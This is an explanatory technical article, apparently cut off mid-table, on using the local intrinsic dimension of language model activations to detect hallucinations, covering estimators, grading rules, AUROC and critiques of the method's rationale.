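# Local intrinsic dimension of language model activations as a signal of hallucination

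## Hallucination detection and the information detectors use

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, sometimes produce fluent but false answers, called hallucinations. Hallucination detection is the task of predicting whether an answer is a hallucination without looking up the truth. Most detectors convert something the model computed while answering into a single score and treat answers with high scores as suspect.

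*Characterizing Truthfulness in Large Language Model Generations with Local Intrinsic Dimension* (Yin, Srinivasa and Chang, 2024) uses a geometric measure of the model's activations to detect hallucinations. The model's internal state at the end of an answer is a list of several thousand numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with that many dimensions. The points around it, which come from other answers, spread in far fewer directions, perhaps ten or twenty. The local intrinsic dimension (LID) at the point estimates how many. The paper proposes that false answers tend to have a higher LID.

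### How a model produces an answer

A language model writes one token, a word or piece of a word, at a time. It uses the question and the text so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software running the model picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again, until the model produces a special end marker or reaches a length limit. If the software always picks the most probable token, the same question gives the same answer every time. If it draws tokens at random according to their probabilities, called sampling, repeated runs can give different answers. A setting called temperature controls how often sampling picks less probable tokens.

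A language model cannot revise a token after generating it, and this alone can produce errors. *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) gives the example of a sentence that begins "Pluto is the smallest". The opening is plausible, since Pluto used to be the smallest planet, but few true sentences start that way. When Azaria and Mitchell gave this opening to GPT-4 in 2023, it continued with "dwarf planet in our solar system", which is false.

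Between the text and the probabilities lies a stack of layers. Llama-2-7B, the smaller of the two models in the main experiments of Yin and colleagues, has 32 of them, and each layer computes a vector of 4,096 numbers for each token. Such a vector is a hidden state, or activation; $h_{l,t}$ denotes the one at layer $l$ and token $t$. Only the final layer's vector at the latest token feeds directly into the choice of the next one:

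$$p(\text{next token}) = \text{softmax}(W h_{L,t} + b)$$

Here $L$ is the last layer, $W$ and $b$ are fixed after training, and softmax turns a list of numbers into probabilities that sum to one. Llama-2-7B has 32 layers, so a ten-token answer produces 320 hidden states, and a detector's designer has to choose which to use.

Most work uses the hidden state of the last answer token. In these models, each token's hidden state depends only on that token and the ones before it, so the last state is the only one that reflects the whole answer. The state at the end of the question is computed before the answer is generated, so it is the same whether the model samples a right or a wrong answer. An average over all tokens includes early states computed without the later tokens.

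The convention of reading the last token assumes that the model stops when it has finished answering. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that names Hartford as the capital of Connecticut and then describes the city. Whether the answer is right depends on the token "Hartford", which may come many words before the last token. Orgad, Toker and colleagues therefore read the hidden state at the exact answer tokens, though finding these usually takes a second language model. *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes worse cases, in which a model answers and then contradicts itself, changes the subject or repeats one sentence until it hits the length limit. Their remedy, first-sentence truncation, is to cut the answer after its first sentence and use the last token of what remains.

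### What counts as a hallucination, and who decides

The word "hallucination" has no agreed meaning. Orgad and colleagues cite a survey that found 31 distinct frameworks for it. In summarisation research, a hallucination is usually content that the source document does not support, even if it is true. Orgad and colleagues instead include every error a model makes. Most question-answering studies do much the same in practice, counting an answer as a hallucination if it fails to match a reference answer. This groups invented names with reasoning errors and common misconceptions, and which answers count as hallucinations depends heavily on how the matching is done.

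The procedure starts with a set of questions with known answers, such as the trivia dataset TriviaQA. The model answers each question, and an automatic rule labels each answer right or wrong by comparing it with the reference answer. The labels apply only to that model's answers, so running a different model on the same questions produces a different labelled set.

The oldest of the common rules is word overlap, usually measured by ROUGE-L, a score first developed for grading summaries. ROUGE-L is based on the longest sequence of words that appears in both the answer and the reference in the same order, gaps allowed. The length of this sequence divided by the length of the answer is the precision $P$, and its length divided by the length of the reference is the recall $R$. The score is $2PR/(P+R)$. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) accepts an answer as correct if it scores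 above 0.3, while Yin and colleagues require 0.5 or more.

Word-overlap scoring can mark a correct answer wrong because it is long, and mark a wrong answer right because it shares a word with the reference. If the reference is "Hartford" and the model answers "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford", one word matches, so $P = 1/6$, $R = 1$ and the score is about 0.29. Both thresholds mark the answer wrong. If the reference is "James Coburn" and the model answers "James Garner", one word of two matches in each direction, so the score is exactly 0.5 and both thresholds mark the answer right. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), a re-examination of how researchers grade detectors, lists both faults, along with the failure to recognise paraphrase. The sensitivity to length is a particular problem because, if the rule tends to mark long answers wrong, any score that rises with length will appear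 to detect hallucinations, regardless of what else it measures.

An entailment model, a classifier trained to decide whether one text follows from another, can assess an answer without counting words. Yin and colleagues use one to check their main rule, testing whether the generated answer follows from the reference answer. In a related check, *INSIDE* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) converts both answers to vectors with a separate language model and accepts the generated answer if the cosine similarity exceeds 0.9.

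More recent studies tend to use a second large language model as a judge, which receives the question, the reference and the answer and returns a verdict. Wang and colleagues first look for an exact string match and send only the remaining answers to the judge. A judge can handle paraphrases and full sentences, but it makes mistakes, and researchers must still decide how to label refusals. *The Illusion of Progress* counts them as hallucinations, while Orgad and colleagues exclude them. *CHORD* (2026), a recent paper on detection across models, groups them with the correct answers, on the grounds that admitting uncertainty is not a confident factual error. A cautious model could get quite different results under these three policies, so scores from studies with different labelling rules are not directly comparable.

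### Scoring a detector: AUROC

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the standard measure of how well a detector's scores separate answers labeled wrong from those labeled right. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen right one.

AUROC is the fraction of pairs of one wrong and one right answer in which the wrong answer scores higher, with a tie counting as half a pair. For example, if three wrong answers score 14, 12 and 9 and three right answers score 11, 8 and 7, there are nine pairs. The wrong answers at 14 and 12 score higher than all three right answers, and the one at 9 scores higher than two of them. Eight of the nine pairs are therefore in the correct order, and the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. A detector that scores answers at random gets 0.5 on average, and a perfect one gets 1.

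AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Adding 100 to all six, or doubling them, leaves it unchanged, so it can be used to compare a dimension estimate with a probability or an entropy. Someone who wants to block suspect answers still has to choose a cut-off, which AUROC does not provide. A cut-off that works on one set of questions may work badly on another, even if the ranking within each set is good.

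### Three families of detector

All the detectors below use the model's own computations and do not check facts with a search engine. Researchers use reference answers only to grade a detector, which has no access to them when it is in use. Every method needs more than the text of the answer. Some need token probabilities, and others need hidden states, which in practice requires a model whose weights are open to the researcher.

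**Uncertainty measures** start from the idea that a model without a firm answer will spread its probability over many. The probability of a whole answer $y$ to a question $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. To estimate predictive entropy, one samples $N$ answers, often ten, and averages their negative log-probabilities:

$$PE(x) \approx -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(y_i \mid x)$$

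Long answers inflate this number. If every token has probability 0.8, a two-token answer has probability 0.64 and a ten-token answer about 0.11. Length-normalised entropy corrects for this by dividing each answer's log-probability by its number of tokens.

Neither version can tell a change of wording from a change of meaning, and this is the problem Kuhn and colleagues set out to solve with semantic entropy. In their example, a model asked for the capital of France answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. Treated as three different answers, these have an entropy of 0.94. But the first two mean the same thing. Merging them gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and an entropy of only 0.33, which is a fairer picture of how unsettled the model is. To do the merging automatically, they run an entailment model on pairs of sampled answers, together with the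 question, and put two answers in one group if each follows from the other. With $p(c \mid x)$ as the total probability of group $c$, semantic entropy is

$$SE(x) = -\sum_{c} p(c \mid x) \log p(c \mid x)$$

The entropies need no labels, but they need several generated answers for every question, and semantic entropy also needs the entailment model. They also miss consistent errors, because a model that gives the same wrong answer every time has low entropy.

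P(True) estimates uncertainty from the model's evaluation of its own answer. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, show the model the question and its proposed answer, ask whether the answer is (A) true or (B) false, and measure the probability of option (A). A low probability suggests the answer may be wrong. In a variant, the prompt first lists several other sampled answers for comparison. The basic form needs one extra run of the model and no training, but the model must be able to handle this kind of question.

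**Trained probes** are small classifiers that take a hidden state as input and output the probability that the text is true. An early example is SAPLMA, by Azaria and Mitchell, a network with three hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units that uses the activations at the final word of a statement. They trained it on true and false sentences from six topics, including cities, animals and chemical elements, holding out one topic at a time for testing. A probe takes little compute to run and needs only a single answer, but training it requires labels, often thousands of them. It can also learn regularities that hold only for the kind of text it was trained on, which testing on a held-out topic can help reveal.

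**Label-free geometric scores** use hidden states too, but replace the classifier with a formula. EigenScore, from Chen and colleagues, measures how widely a model's answers to one question scatter. One samples $K$ answers, ten in their experiments, takes the last-token hidden state of each at the middle layer, and computes the $K \times K$ covariance matrix of these vectors. The matrix has $K$ eigenvalues $\lambda_i$, which express how much the vectors vary along independent directions, and the score is their average logarithm:

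$$E = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \log \lambda_i$$

A small constant, 0.001, added along the diagonal keeps the logarithms finite. The score is low when the ten answers agree in meaning, because their vectors nearly coincide and most eigenvalues are close to zero. It rises as the answers diverge and more eigenvalues become large. EigenScore resembles semantic entropy, but it uses distances between hidden states instead of an entailment model to compare answers. Both methods can miss errors that are repeated identically across answers.

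LID needs only one answer per question. It estimates the dimension from the distances between that answer's last-token hidden state and its nearest neighbors in a reference set of hidden states from answers to other questions. These answers do not need to be labeled right or wrong. Since LID never compares two answers to the same question, the score does not fall merely because the model repeats the same error.

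## What local intrinsic dimension is and how it is estimated

### Counting neighbours to find a dimension

A sheet of paper rolled into a loose scroll sits in three-dimensional space, so it takes three numbers to locate a point on the paper in the room. An ant walking on the paper can move in only two independent directions. The scroll has an ambient dimension of three and an intrinsic dimension of two. Mathematicians call a smooth, possibly curved shape like this a manifold.

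The hidden states of Llama-2-7B have an ambient dimension of 4,096. Intrinsic-dimension methods assume that the states a model produces lie on or near a manifold of much lower dimension. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) estimated this lower dimension in six language models with hidden states of 768 to 2,048 numbers. The estimates peaked at about 19 to 22, which is 1 to 3 per cent of the ambient dimension.

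The dimension can differ from place to place. If someone glues a string to the edge of the scroll, a point in the middle of the paper has dimension two and a point halfway along the string has dimension one. A hallucination detector needs a local estimate, which gives each point its own dimension, because it has to score answers one by one.

We can't see a shape in 4,096 dimensions, but we can estimate its intrinsic dimension by counting points. Given a large sample of points from the shape, we pick one and count how many others lie within a distance $t$ of it. If the sample lies along a line, doubling $t$ doubles the count. On a sheet, it multiplies the count by four, and in a solid block by eight. In $m$ dimensions the count grows as $t^m$, so the growth rate gives $m$. On the scroll, this works only while $t$ is too small to reach the next turn of the paper. Beyond that, the count includes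 points that are close in space but far apart along the sheet, and the scroll begins to look three-dimensional.

### The maximum-likelihood estimate

Levina and Bickel (2004), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Intrinsic Dimension*, turned the counting idea into a formula. They assume that inside a small ball of radius $R$ around the chosen point, the shape is nearly flat and the sample has uniform density. The expected number of sample points $N(t)$ within distance $t$ is then $c\,t^m$, where $m$ is the intrinsic dimension and the constant $c$ depends on the density and the sample size.

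They model the count as a Poisson process, the standard description of events that happen independently of one another at some average rate. The events here are points entering the ball as its radius grows. The rate is the derivative of the expected count:

$$\lambda(t) = c\,m\,t^{m-1}$$

Suppose the ball contains $N$ points, at distances $Q_1 \le Q_2 \le \dots \le Q_N$. The log-likelihood of a Poisson process is the sum of the log rates at the places where a point appeared, minus the rate integrated over the whole range:

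$$\log L = \sum_{j=1}^{N} \log \lambda(Q_j) - \int_0^R \lambda(t)\,dt = N\log c + N \log m + (m-1)\sum_{j=1}^{N} \log Q_j - cR^m$$

The maximum-likelihood estimate is the value of $m$ that, together with the best $c$, makes the observed distances most probable. Setting the derivative with respect to $c$ to zero gives $cR^m = N$, so the expected count matches the observed one. Setting the derivative with respect to $m$ to zero gives

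$$\frac{N}{m} + \sum_{j=1}^{N} \log Q_j - cR^m \log R = 0$$

Replacing $cR^m$ with $N$ and solving for $m$ gives

$$\hat m = \left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \log\frac{R}{Q_j}\right]^{-1}$$

In practice it is easier to fix the number of neighbours $T$ than the radius, and to let the ball reach exactly as far as the $T$-th neighbour, so that $R = Q_T$. That neighbour contributes $\log 1 = 0$, which leaves $T-1$ terms:

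$$\hat m = \frac{T-1}{\log(Q_T/Q_1) + \log(Q_T/Q_2) + \dots + \log(Q_T/Q_{T-1})}$$

The estimate is one divided by the average of these logarithms. It does not depend on the constant $c$, so a point in a crowded region and a point in a sparse one can have the same LID. Yin and colleagues apply this formula to hidden states and call it LID-MLE.

### Two examples by hand

If a point's five nearest neighbours lie at distances 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the outer radius is 5, and the natural logarithms of its ratios to the other four distances are $\log(5/1) = 1.609$, $\log(5/2) = 0.916$, $\log(5/3) = 0.511$ and $\log(5/4) = 0.223$. Their average is 0.815, so the estimate is $1/0.815$, or about 1.2. Neighbour distances tend to be evenly spaced like these when the points lie on a line, so a value near one is reasonable.

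If another point's neighbours lie at distances 4, 4.3, 4.6, 4.8 and 5, the outer radius is the same, but the logarithms are only 0.223, 0.151, 0.083 and 0.041. They average 0.125, so the estimate is about 8.0.

The estimate rises when the neighbours bunch near the outer radius, because most of the volume of a high-dimensional ball is near its surface. If points are spread evenly through a ball in $m$ dimensions, a fraction $u^m$ of them lies within a fraction $u$ of the radius. Half of the points therefore lie further out than $2^{-1/m}$ of the radius, which is 0.5 for a line, 0.93 for ten dimensions and 0.97 for twenty.

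The formula uses only ratios of distances, so multiplying every distance by ten leaves both estimates unchanged. A model or layer with larger activations therefore does not get a higher LID for that reason alone. Adding the same amount to every distance does change the estimate. Distances of 11, 12, 13, 14 and 15 have the same spacing as those in the first example but give an estimate of about 5.4.

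A point can also get a high estimate because it stands apart from its neighbours. Suppose the neighbours in the first example lie on a line, and the central point moves 10 units off that line at a right angle. By the Pythagorean theorem, its distances to them become roughly 10.0, 10.2, 10.4, 10.8 and 11.2, and the estimate jumps from 1.2 to about 13, even though the neighbours still lie on a line. A high LID can therefore mean that the surrounding points spread in many directions or that the point is an outlier, and we can't tell which from the estimate alone.

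Five neighbours are far too few for a reliable estimate. Levina and Bickel show that, if their assumptions hold, the standard error is about $m/\sqrt{T-3}$. This is 71 per cent of the dimension with $T=5$, and about 4.5 per cent with the 500 neighbours that Yin and colleagues use. Levina and Bickel also point out that putting $T-2$ in the numerator instead of $T-1$ removes a small upward bias. This would lower the two estimates above to 0.9 and 6.0, but at $T=500$ it changes the result by only 0.2 per cent.

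### GeoMLE: correcting for curvature and uneven density

Using more neighbours reduces the random error but requires a larger ball, where the assumptions of flatness and even density are less plausible. The resulting bias is usually downward and can be large. *Geometry-Aware Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Intrinsic Dimension* (Gomtsyan, Mokrov and colleagues, 2019) reports a maximum-likelihood estimate of 27 for 1,000 points drawn from a 50-dimensional normal distribution.

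Their correction, GeoMLE, uses the fact that the bias depends on the size of the ball. In an infinitely small ball, any smooth shape is flat and any smooth density is constant, so the bias would vanish. No finite sample has enough points for such a ball, so GeoMLE computes the estimate at several radii and extrapolates to zero. If the plain estimate were 8 at radius 4 and 9 at radius 2, a straight line through these values would reach 10 at radius zero.

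GeoMLE does this with a curve and takes account of how reliable each estimate is. For one point, the procedure runs as follows:

1. Create several bootstrap copies of the reference set, each a random draw of points from the original with replacement.
2. For each $T$ in a chosen range from $T_1$ to $T_2$, compute the distance to the $T$-th neighbour and the maximum-likelihood estimate in every copy.
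3. Average over the copies to get a mean distance $\bar Q_T$ and a mean estimate $\bar m_T$. Record the variance $\sigma_T^2$ of the estimates.
4. Fit a polynomial in the distance to the mean estimates, giving less weight to those with high variance. For a quadratic, this means minimising

$$\sum_{T=T_1}^{T_2} \frac{1}{\sigma_T^2}\left(\bar m_T - m_0 - \zeta_1 \bar Q_T - \zeta_2 \bar Q_T^2\right)^2$$

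5. Report the intercept $m_0$, the value of the fitted curve at radius zero.

The coefficients $\zeta_1$ and $\zeta_2$ absorb the effects of curvature and uneven density, so the method doesn't require knowing either in advance. Yin and colleagues use $t^m$ in the underlying correction to the Poisson rate, where $t$ is the radius, while Gomtsyan and colleagues derive $t^{m+1}$. This makes no practical difference, because the regression fits the correction from the data.

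GeoMLE returned 50.0 on the 50-dimensional example. Gomtsyan and colleagues compared it with five other estimators on 45 synthetic datasets, and it was the most accurate on more than 80 per cent of them. The plain estimate is sometimes more accurate, though. It gave the correct 2.0 for the "Swiss roll", a rolled-up sheet much like the scroll above, while GeoMLE gave 2.6. Extrapolation can overshoot, particularly when the radii in the fit are all far from zero.

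### The detection procedure

Yin and colleagues turn these estimates into a hallucination detector as follows:

1. **Generate.** Have the model answer $n$ questions, one answer each. Their main experiments use 2,000 questions per dataset.
2. **Record.** For each answer, store the hidden state of the last token at every layer.
3. **Choose a layer.** At each layer, estimate the LID of all $n$ states and add up the results. Find the layer with the highest sum and use the one after it:

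$$l^* = \left(\arg\max_l \sum_{i=1}^{n} \hat m\big(h_l^{(i)}\big)\right) + 1$$

Here $h_l^{(i)}$ is the last-token state of answer $i$ at layer $l$. If the sum peaks at layer 15, the detector uses layer 16.

4. **Find neighbours.** At the chosen layer, find the $T$ states closest to the one under test by ordinary Euclidean distance. Leave out the state itself, since a distance of zero would make the logarithm infinite. Their main experiments use $T=500$.
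5. **Score.** Compute LID-MLE or LID-GeoMLE from the distances. The higher the number, the more suspect the answer.

None of these steps uses a truth label, but labels indirectly influenced the layer rule. Yin and colleagues added the extra layer after plotting detection accuracy against layer number on their four datasets and finding that accuracy peaked one or two layers after the summed LID did. Applying the rule to a new model requires no labels, but it assumes that the same offset holds there.

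The method needs a reference set. A single answer has no LID on its own, and its score can change if the other answers change. In the main experiments, the answers under test serve as one another's reference set. A chatbot that receives questions one at a time would instead need stored hidden states from the same model and layer to compare each new answer with. For 2,000 answers there are about two million pairs of states per layer, and computing their distances takes little time compared with generating the answers. GeoMLE needs more computation because it repeats the neighbour search in every bootstrap copy.

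### How accurate the estimates are

Yin and colleagues tested the estimators on artificial data whose intrinsic dimension was known. Each dataset had 1,000 points in 4,096 dimensions. One dataset lay on a sphere of dimension 10, and another followed a normal distribution of dimension 20. They repeated both with added noise. For comparison, they included TwoNN, a widely used estimator that gives a single estimate for a whole dataset.

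| Artificial data | True dimension | MLE | GeoMLE | TwoNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sphere | 10 | 8.6 | 8.7 | 8.8 |
| Sphere with noise | 10 | 11.5 | 9.6 | 14.0 |
| Normal distribution | 20 | 15.5 | 20.3 | 17.5 |
| Normal distribution with noise | 20 | 15.7 | 22.4 | 17.8 |

GeoMLE is closer to the true dimension than the plain estimate in all four cases, though only barely on the clean sphere. TwoNN does slightly better than GeoMLE on the clean sphere and on the noisy normal data, where GeoMLE overshoots. All three estimators give higher values for the 20-dimensional data than for the 10-dimensional data. This is a fairly easy test, because real hidden states need not have such a regular shape and nobody knows their true dimension.

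The estimate also depends on the choice of $T$. In Levina and Bickel's simulations with normally distributed data, it was far too high for the first few values of $T$, close to the true dimension at around 10, and then increasingly too low as $T$ grew. This decline was greater in higher dimensions and smaller in larger samples. They chose to average over $T$ from 10 to 20. Their theory requires the number of neighbours to be a vanishing fraction of the sample size.

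With 500 neighbours out of 2,000 answers, the ball around each answer contains a quarter of the dataset, so it is only loosely "local". Yin and colleagues also found that detection improved as they added neighbours, and was best when $T$ approached the size of the whole reference set. At that setting, the formula summarises how far an answer lies from nearly all the others. It is therefore hard to explain the method's success as the result of measuring the dimension of a small patch of manifold. The outlier effect in the off-the-line example fits better, though Yin and colleagues do not test that explanation.

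Across the settings Yin and colleagues tried, the typical LID ranged from 6 to 30. It fell as $T$ increased, as in Levina and Bickel's simulations. It also fell when they enlarged the reference set and kept $T$ fixed, whereas in the simulations a larger sample packed the $T$ neighbours into a smaller ball and moved the estimate up towards the truth. If the size of the ball were all that mattered, adding reference points should raise the LID, as reducing $T$ does. Yin and colleagues do not explain the difference.

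An LID of 14 therefore means little without the $T$ and $n$ used to estimate it. Values from studies that used different settings are not comparable, and a cut-off chosen with 2,000 reference answers may be wrong with 500.

### Does the true dimension exist?

Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, raise the more basic problem that the quantity these formulas are supposed to estimate is always zero in a language model.

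Their argument starts from the formal definition of dimension at a point. Let $\mu(B(x,r))$ be the probability that a random hidden state falls within distance $r$ of the state $x$. The pointwise dimension is

$$d(x) = \lim_{r \to 0} \frac{\log \mu(B(x,r))}{\log r}$$

If the probability shrinks as $r^m$, the ratio tends to $m$, which matches the counting argument above. The maximum-likelihood method and TwoNN both estimate this limit.

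A language model has a finite vocabulary, and every text has a finite length, so the possible texts are countable, meaning they could be put in a numbered list. A model with fixed weights turns each text into one hidden state per token and layer, so the reachable states are countable too. Each state that occurs at all then has some positive probability $p$, and any ball around it, however small, has at least that probability. As the ball shrinks, the numerator, which is the log of the ball's probability, stays between $\log p$ and zero, while the denominator, which is the log of its radius, goes to minus infinity. The limit is therefore zero for every answer, true or false.

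Schulte and Rügamer treat text as a special case, although all data stored on a computer are finite and the same argument could be made against assigning a dimension to any of them. They reply that the pixels of a digital image approximate something continuous, and it makes sense to imagine images between two given ones, whereas there is no comparable continuum between two words.

The estimators measure how quickly points accumulate at the distances where neighbours lie, not in the limit of zero distance. Levina and Bickel noted that dimension depends on scale in this way. For example, a line with a little noise around it looks two-dimensional from close up and one-dimensional from further away. If LID is read as a summary of neighbour distances at one scale, it is consistent with a dimension of zero at infinitely small scale. But if LID is read this way, an LID of 12 does not show that the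 model's state has twelve real degrees of freedom.

Yin and colleagues gave a similar reply in 2024, arguing that bias does not matter when an application only needs to compare values. Detection is such an application, since AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. The bias in the simulations also tends to preserve order, though it compresses the scale. The plain estimate was 8.6 for a true dimension of 10, 15.5 for 20 and 27 for 50.

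Schulte and Rügamer accept that estimates with a consistent bias can still be compared, but they argue that the bias is not consistent across layers. A neural network layer can stretch distances only up to some fixed factor, at least for inputs of bounded size, so it cannot raise the pointwise dimension. Yet estimates rise through the early layers of many networks, so they cannot be tracking the true dimension there, even with a constant error. When Schulte and Rügamer ran 10,000 Wikipedia passages through three language models, they found that the distances to near and far neighbours grew by similar amounts in the early layers. This pushes the ratios towards one and raises the estimate, as adding 10 to every distance did in the example above.

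This second argument is a weaker objection to hallucination detection than to studies of layers. The detector compares different answers at the same layer, with the same $T$ and the same reference set, and the argument does not rule out a useful ranking of those answers. It does affect the choice of layer, which depends on comparing summed estimates across layers. The countable-set argument affects how the ranking is interpreted. If all the true dimensions are zero, right and wrong answers have the same true dimension, so a ranking that separates them must reflect some other difference in how their neighbours are spaced. Experiments are needed to test whether the ranking does separate them.

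Schulte and Rügamer suggest that part of that other difference might lie in how evenly the variance of the hidden states is spread over straight-line directions. In their three models, the estimated dimension rose and fell across layers together with an entropy of the eigenvalues, which measures this evenness. They propose treating dimension estimates of hidden states as a reflection of this spread. Their evidence concerns averages over whole layers, so it doesn't show whether the spread also explains differences between individual answers.

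### Other quantities with similar names

Several other measures of language models are called "intrinsic dimension" or something similar. They differ mainly in which points they use and whether they produce one number per answer, per text or per layer.

**One dimension per dataset.** TwoNN uses only the distances $r_1$ and $r_2$ from each point to its two nearest neighbours. If the density is roughly constant over that short distance, the logarithm of $r_2/r_1$ has an average of $1/d$, where $d$ is the dimension. A simple version of the estimator therefore averages the logarithm over all $n$ points and inverts the result:

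$$\hat d = \left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log\frac{r_{i,2}}{r_{i,1}}\right]^{-1}$$

This is the maximum-likelihood formula with $T=2$, pooled over the dataset. The pooling is necessary because a single ratio is too noisy to use. The resulting estimate describes a whole layer, so it can't be used to tell which of two answers is more likely to be a hallucination. Wang and colleagues use TwoNN this way to choose which layer to train a probe on.

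Whether a measure is local depends partly on how its formula is applied. *Less is More* (2025) makes TwoNN local by running it separately on each token's neighbourhood, with 128 neighbours in one experiment, which gives every token its own value. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) applies the Levina and Bickel formula with 20 neighbours to hidden states from 50 school mathematics problems. It calls the result a local intrinsic dimension, but it pools the logarithms from all the states into one number per layer, which a detector could not use to rank answers.

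A text of 1,000 tokens produces 1,000 hidden states at each layer, and these also form a cloud of points whose intrinsic dimension can be estimated. Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues (2025), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models*, do this for 2,244 passages of 1,024 tokens each. They look for a token's neighbours among the other tokens in the same passage, whereas Yin and colleagues, in estimating LID, look among the last tokens of other answers.

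Viswanathan and colleagues report that token clouds typically have a dimension of around 10, while last-token states from many texts give around 40. Shuffling the words of a passage raises the dimension of its token cloud, but earlier work they cite found that shuffling lowers the dimension of last-token states. A finding about one dimension is therefore no evidence about the other. The token-cloud version needs long texts, preferably of 500 tokens or more, so it is of little use for an answer of a few words.

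**Spectral measures of spread** use the singular values of a matrix of hidden states. These values express how strongly the states extend along each of a set of perpendicular directions. Two examples are EigenScore, described earlier, and RankMe, which Wang and colleagues test as another way to choose a layer. RankMe divides the singular values by their sum to get proportions $p_k$ and computes $\exp(-\sum_k p_k \log p_k)$. If five singular values are equal and the rest are zero, the result is 5.

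*D-Score* (Raimondi, Evangelista and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler count to detect hallucinations. It takes the hidden states of all the tokens in one text and counts the singular values that are at least $1/\tau$ of the largest. With singular values of 100, 40, 12 and 5 and $\tau = 10$, the score is 3, because only 5 is less than a tenth of 100. As with LID, a higher score means a text is more suspect. Raimondi and colleagues distinguish the score from intrinsic dimension in the usual statistical sense.

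Intrinsic dimension and spectral measures differ when a shape bends. A circle has an intrinsic dimension of one because any small piece of it is nearly a line. A spectral measure gives a value of two because the whole circle does not fit on a line. A curve that winds through a hundred perpendicular directions still has an intrinsic dimension of one, but its spectral measure can be close to a hundred.

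## Why false answers might have higher dimension, and tests of that explanation

The LID formula uses only distances between hidden states, so nothing in it explains why the result should have anything to do with truth. Yin and colleagues propose that false answers have a higher dimension because they mix two kinds of text. Their argument has four premises:

1. Human language is structured, so the hidden states that represent it lie on a low-dimensional manifold.
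2. True answers resemble human language.
3. A false answer joins a prompt written by a human to a continuation that follows the model's own, more complex distribution.
4. Mixing two distributions raises the dimension.

A distribution here is a pattern of which texts are likely and which are not.

### Problems with the premises

One test question is who played the title role in the Flint films. The correct answer is James Coburn, but the model answered John Cusack. Both are film actors, and a person with a poor memory might give either name, so grammar and fluency can't explain why true answers would be closer to human language than false ones. The premise has to mean that true answers are closer to what well-informed people write. This is plausible, because a model learns from text in which "Coburn" and "Flint" occur together, but Yin and colleagues do not test it separately.

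The claim that false answers are mixtures has a similar gap. In the detection experiments, the model writes all the answers, so a right answer also combines a human prompt with the model's continuation. To count only the false answers as mixtures, one must assume that the model's right answers follow the human distribution and its wrong answers depart from it, which comes close to assuming the conclusion.

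There is good evidence that hidden states have a low dimension compared with the thousands of numbers in each vector, but this is true for both right and wrong answers. The explanation also assumes that less structured text has a higher dimension, and the evidence for that depends on which points are measured together. Viswanathan and colleagues note that shuffling text raises the dimension of the set of token states from a single passage but lowers the dimension of a set of last-token states from many texts. LID uses last-token states, so the second result is more relevant, and it is evidence against the assumption.

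That result doesn't settle the question either. When every text in a dataset is shuffled, the estimate measures how the shuffled texts are arranged relative to one another. A hallucination detector compares a false answer with many other answers, some of them correct. The false answer could have a high LID among those answers even if a set of only false answers had a low dimension.

The premise that mixing raises the dimension is wrong if "mixture" has its usual statistical meaning, where each point comes from one source or the other. If every point lies on either an east-west road or a north-south road, nearly every point has neighbours only along its own road, so the dimension is one. The dimension is one even at the crossroads, because doubling the radius only doubles the number of points inside it.

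The same holds in higher dimensions. Let a share $a$ of the points come from a source with dimension $m_1$ and the rest from a source with dimension $m_2$. At a place where both sources have points, the probability of landing within distance $r$ is roughly

$$a\,c_1 r^{m_1} + (1-a)\,c_2 r^{m_2}$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ depend on the densities. If the dimensions are 5 and 10, halving $r$ divides the first term by 32 and the second by 1,024. The first term soon dominates, and the pointwise dimension is 5, the lower of the two.

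The dimension of a set of points rises when each point combines two independent sources of variation. For example, if the points vary independently in their east–west and north–south positions, they fill a square and the dimension is two. False answers might have higher dimension for a similar reason. The right answer to a question depends only on the question, whereas a guess also depends on the associations the model draws on. If those associations vary independently of the question, the hidden states of guesses can spread in extra directions.

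This version of the argument avoids the problem with statistical mixtures and doesn't need a contrast between human and machine authorship, though Yin and colleagues do not put it this way. It also implies that LID might miss common misconceptions. The model makes these errors reliably, with little guesswork, so they might add few extra directions and get a low LID.

### LID at each position in an answer

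Yin and colleagues report two tests of the mixing hypothesis. In one, they took TriviaQA questions that the model had answered wrongly and ran the model on both its own wrong answer and the reference answer. They estimated LID at every token and grouped the tokens by their relative position in the answer. On average, the reference answers had lower LID at every stage. Their LID also fell sharply near the end, but the wrong answers' LID did not.

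The position test compares right answers written by people with wrong answers written by the model, so either authorship or truth would explain its result. Separating the two would require both right and wrong answers from people and from the model. People's wrong answers should have low LID if authorship explains the result and high LID if truth does.

The main detection experiments hold authorship constant, since they compare the model's right answers with its wrong ones. LID still separates the two groups to some extent, so authorship can't fully explain why detection works. But this also means that the detection results give no particular support to an explanation based on mixing human and machine text.

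The choice of reference points creates another difficulty. For this test, Yin and colleagues looked for neighbours among a separate set of complete, correct answers. A reference answer resembles those points more closely as it nears its end, because it too is becoming a complete, correct answer. LID is higher for points that stand apart from their neighbours, so the sharp drop could simply reflect this growing similarity. A set of complete wrong answers might have produced a different pattern.

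### Completing half of a correct answer

In the other test, Yin and colleagues deliberately created mixtures by giving the model a question and the first part of the correct answer, then letting it write the rest. They print five examples, and the table gives the LID at the last token of each answer.

| Correct answer | Model's own answer | Model's completion of a correct opening |
|---|---|---|
| James Coburn: 4.79 | John Cusack: 5.05 | James Garner: 6.98 |
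| Dr Josef Venglos: 5.74 | 1970s Celtic manager Jock Stein: 6.87 | Dr Josef Smeda: 7.46 |
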